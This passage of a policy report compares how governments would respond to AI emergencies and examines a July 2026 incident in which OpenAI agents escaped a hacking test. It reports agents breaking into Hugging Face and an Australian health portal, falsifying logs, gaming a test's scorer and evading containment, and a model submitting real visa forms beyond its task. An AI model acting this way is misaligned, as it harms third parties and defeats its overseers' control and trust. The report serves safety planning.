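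| California | Does not apply | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Proposed in November 2026 |
| New York | Does not apply | 72 hours, from January 2027 | None written for AI |
| European Union | General crisis arrangements | 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | Yes, for models on the European market |
| United Kingdom | A long-term risk in the 2023 register | None specific to AI | General emergency regulations |
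| Australia | General crisis framework | None specific to AI | Some powers over critical infrastructure |

None of these governments appears to have published a national plan for responding to a specific AI worst case, as Britain has for a pandemic. They would rely on all-hazards arrangements and plans for cyberattacks. They name AI worst cases mostly in rules on what companies must prepare for.

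### China

China comes closest to naming an AI emergency in a national plan. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, write in *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026) that China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. They say the plan lists AI security as a potential disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks.

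China's national emergency plan of February 2025, the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *国家突发事件总体应急预案*, divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order. It gives examples of each, and AI is not among them. AI security appears only once, at the end of a long list of things officials should monitor, which also includes the weather, infectious diseases and unusual movements in financial markets.

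An AI disaster would still come under the plan because of its effects. If an AI agent hacked into a city's systems, officials would treat the hack as a cybersecurity accident, and the Cyberspace Administration of China would coordinate the response. If someone used AI to make a virus, the National Health Commission would lead the medical work.

Officials grade most emergencies by harm and reach as ordinary, relatively serious, major or especially major. County governments normally command the response to an ordinary emergency, city governments to a relatively serious one, and provincial governments to anything worse. In an especially major emergency, the national leadership makes the main decisions and can set up a national command. The response also has four levels, but more specialised plans set the exact conditions for starting each one. The four phases of the work are preventing risks,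 monitoring and warning, handling the emergency, and recovery. Grundy and Sadler also mention separate national guidelines that set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

Parts of the plan are close to Clarke's advice. The plan tells officials to practise "extreme-case thinking" (极限思维). When an event is improbable, highly dangerous and out of the ordinary, they must raise the response level decisively. They must also report at once any incident that could grow into a major one, even if it is below the usual threshold. These instructions let officials act before establishing that a disaster is likely, which British officials were slow to do in early 2020. But the plan doesn't explain how to recognise these improbable events early, or how many false alarms a province should accept.

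The plan is also better suited to some AI disasters than others. The Emergency Response Law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024) defines an emergency as an event that happens suddenly and causes, or may cause, serious harm to society. A hacked power grid would qualify. But if people gradually handed decisions to AI systems over ten years, until they could no longer take them back, there might never be a day when an official could declare an emergency.

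The plan requires an organisation involved in an emergency to report it truthfully, but doesn't specify within how many hours. Separate rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a relatively serious incident and most other network operators four. Once officials have issued a warning, they can close public places and suspend business, production and transport. They could presumably use those powers against an AI service, although the plan never mentions AI models.

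### The United States

If AI caused a blackout in the United States, the federal government would respond much as it would after a storm. The president can declare an emergency under the Stafford Act, normally when a governor asks, and FEMA then coordinates the aid. A 2016 presidential directive on serious cyberattacks assigned the FBI to investigate the attacker and the Department of Homeland Security to help the victims. The department now does this through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

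The division of labour between the FBI and CISA works best when there is an attacker to catch. If a model breaks into a network without anyone telling it to, the FBI may end up investigating a company while CISA needs that company's engineers to stop the model.

The White House tried to adapt these arrangements in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It asked CISA to add AI to its playbooks for cyber incidents and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help incident-response teams prepare for AI failures. CNAS called the plan a high-level blueprint that left open who had the authority to carry it out. CNAS recommended regular exercises that included AI companies, a review after every serious incident, and a plan for making companies share information if voluntary sharing proved inadequate. It also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the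 Commerce Department, to lead the government's work on AI risks.

President Trump instead chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the "Super Intelligence Force" he announced on 4 October 2026. Five days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the federal personnel office, none of whom runs an emergency service.

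Clayton's remit includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is also expected to examine how companies report incidents and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). In early December, while the report was still pending, Wasinger and Yang (2026) urged the force to prepare in case other safeguards fail, in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

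The force moved faster on reporting. Within days of its creation, it told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." One reason was a disclosure from Anthropic, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's site and submitted that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

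At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for incident preparation and response. The task force cannot create a legal duty to report just by announcing one, so a company that kept quiet would be more likely to anger the president than to be fined. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, the task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. That could encourage honest reports, but it might also let a company escape the consequences of its own carelessness by reporting it.

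The federal government also has a Justice Department task force on super intelligence, announced on 5 November. Its job is to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It could help punish someone who misused a model, but it would not run the response while the harm was happening.

No federal statute appears to specifically authorize an official to order a developer to switch off a model. Older laws might be used instead. The Communications Act, for example, lets the president close communications facilities once he has proclaimed a state or threat of war. Lawyers would argue over whether that power covers a data centre, and in an emergency they might have only hours to do so.

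### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures that month showed how hard it can be to tell whether an AI emergency has begun. Within about a week, problems hit Microsoft, Chase Bank, air traffic control and the National Security Agency, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026). People could not travel, work or access their bank accounts. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information that the failures were related to each other or to a malign actor.

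The Wall Street Journal gave a different account, which appears in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It attributed the outages to patches, software updates that close security holes, which organisations had installed after AI tools found the holes. If the Journal is right, the outages had a common cause that involved neither an attack nor an escaped model. They resulted from a defensive use of AI that its supporters recommend.

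This case would be difficult for any of the arrangements described here. A developer whose model correctly finds a flaw has no incident to report. Emergency services can deal with grounded flights and closed banks without knowing the cause. But someone also had to decide whether organisations should stop installing the patches, and that decision depended heavily on the cause.

The White House responded by replacing the national cyber director. The Journal also reported that senators had questioned the nominee to lead CISA about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff. If the cuts go ahead, CISA may have fewer people to act on a larger number of reports.

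### California and New York

Two states, including California, impose the firmest reporting duties in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

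The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

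California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that arises in certain ways, including through help with biological weapons, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks and how they would respond to an incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

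The visa applications would probably not have met the definition, because nobody was hurt and the model was not deceiving Anthropic. The escape of July 2026 is a closer case. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Nobody was injured, so SB 53 covered the incident only if the false logs count as deceiving the developer and raised the risk of catastrophe enough, and a developer can dispute both points. Woo would want analysts to study near misses like these, but a law that applies only after an injury will miss most of them.

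New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has happened, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. A 15-day deadline gives a developer time to write a careful account that helps the state learn from an incident, but it is far too long for stopping an agent that is still active, and even 72 hours would be slow.

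Both laws could also face opposition from the federal government. The Justice Department's new task force takes over the work of an earlier one, announced in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

California's officials recognise that their state lacks the power to respond to an AI emergency. In a report published on 16 November, the governor's administration proposed letting officials order a company to halt a model immediately. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would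 then investigate what had happened.

Of the governments considered here, California has the most specific proposal for stopping a model, and it deals sensibly with false alarms by making the order temporary and easy to challenge. But "compelling evidence" is a demanding standard when officials may discover a danger only hours before it does harm, and it could bring back the problem that the Chinese instruction to escalate is meant to avoid. The recommendation is also not binding, so California cannot shut down a model in this way until the legislature passes a law.

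### The European Union

The European Union has the strongest power over models. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. These companies must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

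A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for this. A signatory has 2 days to make a first report if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The breach category includes a model copying its own weights to another computer, so companies have to report some losses of control even if nobody is hurt, including near misses that SB 53 would leave out. Signatories must also always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

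These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $70 billion could be fined up to $2.1 billion.

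The Commission can use these powers well against a company that sells a model with weak safeguards, but they are less useful in a fast emergency. Officials would normally gather evidence and talk to the company first. Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe also does not stop copies already running elsewhere, and an incident during a test in California might never involve the European market.

The AI Office does not send rescuers. If an AI-enabled attack cut off power in several member states, national governments would lead the response. The Commission's emergency centre could send generators and other help, and the Council could bring governments together through its Integrated Political Crisis Response procedure. Both arrangements are for any kind of crisis, and little connects them to the EU's fairly detailed list of AI worst cases for companies.

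### The United Kingdom

British officials have written a reasonable worst case for each acute risk in the National Risk Register. The 2023 edition, however, treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually weakens a country, and mentioned misinformation and lost economic competitiveness. Chronic risks did not get a scenario with a casualty estimate, so no department had to estimate how many people an AI disaster might affect.

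The register does cover some of the likely effects. The 2025 edition included cyberattacks on electricity, health and telecommunications, as well as a failure of the national electricity network. A department that prepares for a long power cut is therefore also preparing for an AI-enabled attack on the grid. Officials have no similar preparation to draw on for a model that its developer could not switch off.

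The UK government could act under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which defines an emergency by the damage it threatens, not by its cause. Threats to human welfare count, including disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food, water or energy. If existing laws would be too slow or inadequate, ministers can make temporary regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament to ban activities, requisition property and give instructions to companies. They can do this when an emergency is about to start. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days.

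These powers are broad enough for ministers to close a British data centre, but no government has used them, even during Covid. They apply only within the UK, so ministers could not order a company in San Francisco to shut down its servers, though they might be able to make British networks block access to them.

British ministers would also depend on others to warn them of an AI emergency. Developers have no general legal duty to report AI incidents to the government, and AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. AISI has some of the best technical knowledge of any government body, but it is a research organisation and has no power to restrict a model.

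### Australia

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. The closest category in that framework is a cyber incident, for which the cybersecurity minister leads the response and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it. Grundy and Sadler want the framework to list AI as a separate hazard with its own plan.

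They argue that the cyber incident category fits AI emergencies badly. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, the chatbot is working normally and nobody has stolen anything. If a model copies itself and avoids its operator's control, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour. Officials who treated either as a cyber incident might call in the wrong people and follow the wrong instructions.

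All-hazards planning works for the consequences of an AI emergency, since paramedics treat the victims of an epidemic the same way whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, but it doesn't help officials stop the cause. Only a few people know how to restrict a particular model, and they work for AI companies and data centres that have no connection with Australia's emergency services. Grundy and Sadler's strongest point is that officials should meet these people before a crisis. That requires a contact list, agreed procedures and some exercises, which would be much cheaper than a complete set of AI emergency services.

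Australia also has powers it could extend. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, operators must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, and the government can direct them to act, or step in itself, if they can't or won't deal with an attack. Grundy and Sadler point out that the law does not treat the most advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk, and they recommend making sure the law clearly covers the companies that provide this computing. Most of those companies are American, so even a well-drafted Australian law would need cooperation from the US government. The case for that cooperation has become more practical since an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal.

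### The US–China channel

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to arrange how they would warn each other. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was to take place by November.

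The two leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He had also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

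So the leaders, at least, held an exchange by the deadline. Neither Rediff nor KJZZ describes a separate session where technical officials compared tests or agreed how to use the channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Nothing announced in Shenzhen appears to answer those questions.

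The specialists VOA interviewed differ over what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce far more alerts, each revealing to a rival something about what American or Chinese models can do. Limiting alerts to serious harm would protect more secrets, but the alerts might come too late to prevent that harm.

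An early alert would be most useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack, as the officers do in Clarke's story about Karachi. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States. A message explaining what had happened could stop them from retaliating if they believed it. They would have more reason to believe it if the channel had already carried accurate messages about smaller incidents, which is an argument for Triolo's lower threshold.

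Triolo also points out that before a government can pass on a warning, it needs a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. China has short deadlines for reporting cyber incidents. Under the strictest US requirement now in force, companies report to an office in California, which might not receive a report until 15 days after the company discovered the problem. The US government could not warn Beijing before then unless the company had chosen to tell federal officials.

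## Whether AI emergency plans would work

A government that learns of an AI incident within minutes still needs to know how to respond. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to work this out for the United States. They imagined a system escaping control, foreign actors stealing a powerful model, and users getting a public model to help with a biological weapon. Their recommendations included a hotline staffed by specialists, government auditors inside AI companies, regular drills, and triggers for activating an emergency plan.

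Two later proposals, a July 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues and Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework, go into more detail. In both, someone detects the problem, someone with authority escalates the response, and engineers contain the system. Gruetzemacher's framework adds recovery but does not explain how to detect an incident or verify that an alarm is real.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers. The break-in is a good case for checking these steps because OpenAI published a detailed chronology.

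| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's research network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After a server fails, a second alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of it. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
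| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |

### Three alerts

Developers have to do most of the work of detecting AI emergencies, by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. Somani and colleagues found that outsiders do little to check this work, and that experts disagree about the best warning signs. If someone downloads a model and modifies it, there may be no one monitoring it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a list of warning signs and a severity scale. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people time to notice.

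At OpenAI, detection worked better than these criticisms suggest. Ordinary security monitoring raised the first alert two weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using a server to exchange messages. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how important the messages were. After a second alert, staff repaired the server and restricted what agents could do with it, then let the tests resume. The company accepts that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

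The failure was therefore mainly in escalation. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had warned that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In August 2026, OpenAI was still writing its own thresholds and clarifying who could decide to pause a test or isolate a system.

A company could set a simple threshold, stopping a test whenever an agent gains access that nobody gave it and requiring approval from someone outside the team before restarting. This rule would have applied by 5 July at the latest, six days before the attack. A pause that costs $200,000 in lost work is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing a break-in that would do $20 million of damage. The rule would produce false alarms, especially in tests where the model's task is to break into systems, but staff can distinguish the assigned target from the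 company's own servers.

### When a government should step in

Governments need thresholds too, and theirs are harder to set because their measures do more harm. Gruetzemacher sorts these measures into three classes:

- Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, and a developer can usually manage it alone.
- Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres, cutting network connections and disabling robots.
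- Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could affect billions of people.

He suggests that officials move up a class when the incident has done about as much damage as the stronger measure would do. This keeps the response in proportion, but it could make officials wait too long. Suppose cutting a country's networks would cost $50 billion, and an incident has done $1 billion of damage so far, with the total doubling every day. Officials who waited for the damage to reach $50 billion would wait nearly six days, and the next day would add another $50 billion. They should instead compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage still to come. If a shutdown could avert $1 trillion of damage, even a 5 per cent chance of doing so would justify it.

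*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that countries must warn each other early enough for other governments to help with containment.

Gruetzemacher's framework is least convincing on Class 2. He says shutting off the power requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but concedes in a footnote that officials may not get that confidence quickly. He also suggests that operators might need standing instructions to shut off the power if nobody can reach the people in charge. That would be very dangerous, because operators could then deliberately cause a blackout in response to an ordinary communications failure.

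### Containing a system and keeping it contained

The Hugging Face incident required only Class 0 measures, but even these took time. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the computers, and its agents were apparently trying to pass a test, not to survive. A government searching for copies on other people's machines would probably need longer.

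Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment from "threat neutralization", which means removing the danger before lifting the restrictions. Without it, he warns, the incident can start again, as happened in July. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used, but the agents found another and reached the internet a day after the tests resumed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained control of a server with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind.

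His proposals for neutralizing a hostile system are much more speculative. He discusses another researcher's idea for an AI program that would hunt down the escaped one. He accepts that such a program is hypothetical and would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so a government might end up with two systems it could not control. Replacing all the affected computers and networks would be more reliable, but he doubts anyone would do it unless the damage were close to existential.

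In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, makes a more modest proposal. Brennen (2026) points out in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. In-Q-Tel therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan for those weeks. For a customer-service agent, the plan might be to stop it issuing refunds and pass those requests to staff. In-Q-Tel also wants organisations to decide in advance who is in charge, when to watch a system instead of stopping it, and how to preserve the evidence.

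These plans require few resources, and people can use them without knowing what caused the emergency. In-Q-Tel asks for one before a system is deployed, but developers need one before they first test a model with tools. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Recovery

Recovery from a Class 0 incident is mostly a job for engineers. OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems and decided case by case which work could resume. After a Class 1 or 2 response, governments would also have to repair the damage their own measures caused. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital networks for days could disrupt supply chains, and that losing power could cut off medical equipment. He says researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no state has acted on their work.

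He argues that securing food, medicine and backup power in advance would make officials more willing to order a shutdown when one was necessary. Without these preparations, a threat to turn off the power is not very credible, because everyone knows how much harm it would do. The same preparations would also help after an earthquake.

### How late the warnings came

In a second case, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

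*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a standard for judging such delays. Before deploying an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case" explaining why the model was safe. If an event later weakened a claim in that document, the company would have 24 hours to tell a government agency, so that the agency could coordinate containment.

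By this standard, OpenAI told Australia at least nine days late, even if it learned of the access on the last day of August. But OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the access, so no reporting deadline could have prevented most of the delay. A government that wants earlier warnings also needs to monitor its own portals.

OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face the same day. But if the company had claimed in a safety case that its test environment was secure, the alert of 27 June would have weakened that claim, and a report would have been due on 28 June, 13 days before the attack. The proposal as written, however, would probably not have covered the prototype, because it applies to models that a company is about to deploy.

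A report made within 24 hours will often be incomplete or wrong. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach traces how Hugging Face's account changed. The company first disclosed access to limited internal data on 16 July, published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, and corrected a statement about third parties on 30 July. Officials can still use an early report to begin containment if they treat it as provisional and do not punish honest mistakes.

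### Depending on the company that caused the incident

Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London, notes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. In an emergency, officials may have to rely for this information on the company with the most to lose from a full account.

OpenAI did let outsiders examine its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at the company by two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. In a summary, Greenblatt adds that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved message board and that some efforts to deceive the test's scoring system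 involved trying to tamper with logs. Investigators of a future incident may therefore have to check whether the records are reliable.

But OpenAI decided what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. The web version of their report gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Either way, they were not asked to judge how OpenAI responded between 19 and 25 July, which is what someone writing an emergency plan most needs to know.

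METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. AI companies have good reasons to protect their trade secrets, but a government could require investigators to keep them confidential.

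### Rehearsing a robot insurgency

RAND ran the fullest published exercise on an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

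In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

Their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI system had escaped, and they could hardly do both. They also found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

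Participants thought the government had little ability to shut down selected machines, because it did not know which were most vulnerable and would need help from the companies that made and operated them. Much of the expertise was also in private AI companies. Participants wanted a detailed response plan and said the United States had not done the work needed to write one or carry it out.

This exercise is good evidence of what officials would want to know. It cannot show that a shutdown would work, because the participants only discussed one, or that agents could spread so far, because the designers assumed it. RAND also told the participants who was responsible after a week. In the real incident, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents nine days after it began, and only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, the victim. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer,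 apparently without either company realising the link.

Schneier (2026) observes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The RAND sessions suggest that this is because officials who suspected China would have had several days to choose a response before anyone could show that the attack was an accident.

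No government appears to have published results from a national AI exercise on the scale of Britain's Exercise Cygnus. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-plays about fictional AI systems. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos just as officials need to use it. Such role-plays could teach a team to make decisions with incomplete information, but they would not test whether a country could disconnect its data centres.

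### Agreements drafted in advance

Officials in RAND's scenario would have had to negotiate with China while the agents were spreading. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, so that governments have a text to work from. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces the use of gases called hydrofluorocarbons. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments agreed to adopt it.

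Chatham House says governments must settle an agreement's main obligations and wording in advance, divide it into separate parts that they can adapt to the crisis, and be ready to use existing means of enforcement. It also wants each country to have emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to courts.

The Kigali example supports only part of this, because diplomats knew which gases they wanted to restrict and had years to discuss them, while an AI agreement might have to cover a system nobody has seen before. The example also shows that a draft can take a long time to win political support. A short protocol would be more useful during an emergency. For example, the United States and China could agree now on what evidence each would provide to show that an attack was an accident. They would need to agree before an incident, since neither would want to reveal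 its methods of investigation while it suspected the other.

### Is ordinary emergency capacity enough?

A sceptic could argue that none of this requires special plans for AI. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies connected their investigations. Hugging Face's security team did not need to know who owned the agents. Ordinary monitoring had also raised the alerts at OpenAI. The company wrote in its technical report that basics such as limiting access and separating systems are as important as ever. All-hazards plans would also cover the consequences of an attack.

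This argument is strong, and it supports spending most of the money on general defences, which the industry already relies on. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) uses the usual phases of a cyber response, from preparation through containment to a review afterwards, and Gruetzemacher starts from a similar list.

But six days after the attack at Hugging Face was stopped, agents were still gaining control inside OpenAI's network, and only the developer could turn them off. A victim needs a way to find the developer quickly, which ordinary emergency planning does not provide. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

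Some AI incidents will not look like intrusions. Microsoft says traditional security tools monitor things like network traffic, logins and file changes. An AI failure may instead appear as strange answers, a sudden rise in complaints or different behaviour after an update.

The best answer is therefore to supplement existing capacity with rules for stopping a model, people who can interpret AI records, monitoring of the models themselves, and the contacts at developers that Grundy and Sadler recommend.

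### What anyone has tried

Untested capacity is one sign of a fantasy document, and the measures proposed for AI differ greatly in how far anyone has tried them.

| Measure | Experience so far | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a test and isolate its servers | OpenAI did this in July 2026, after the attack | The developer |
| Trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face and OpenAI did this by comparing evidence | The victim and the developer |
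| Install automatic circuit-breakers | Stock exchanges, power grids and reactors use them | AI companies and data centres |
| Cut networks across a country | Governments have done this during protests, but not to contain AI | Network operators and other countries |
| Shut down electricity to stop an AI system | None | Power companies |
| Hunt an escaped system with another one | None | Developers able to build it |

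The analogy behind AI circuit-breakers is partly sound. A stock exchange can halt trading because all the trades pass through it, and an engineer can shut down a reactor because it is in one place. A data centre can likewise cut off its own machines, but no single switch can stop agents running all over the world. Gruetzemacher also sensibly requires that a breaker leave the system disconnected if the breaker itself fails.

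The larger measures are not yet fantasy documents, because Gruetzemacher acknowledges the gaps in his framework. He says it does not explain how countries would coordinate or how to tell an accident from a hostile system, although his choice of response depends on that difference. The framework would become a fantasy document if a government copied its three classes into a national plan without acquiring the switches, staff and food supplies they require.

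OpenAI's new escalation rules could also reassure people without changing much. An outsider could test them by choosing a model, asking the company without warning to find and stop every copy, and timing the response. In July 2026, ten days passed between the alert and the shutdown of the last version the company reported finding.
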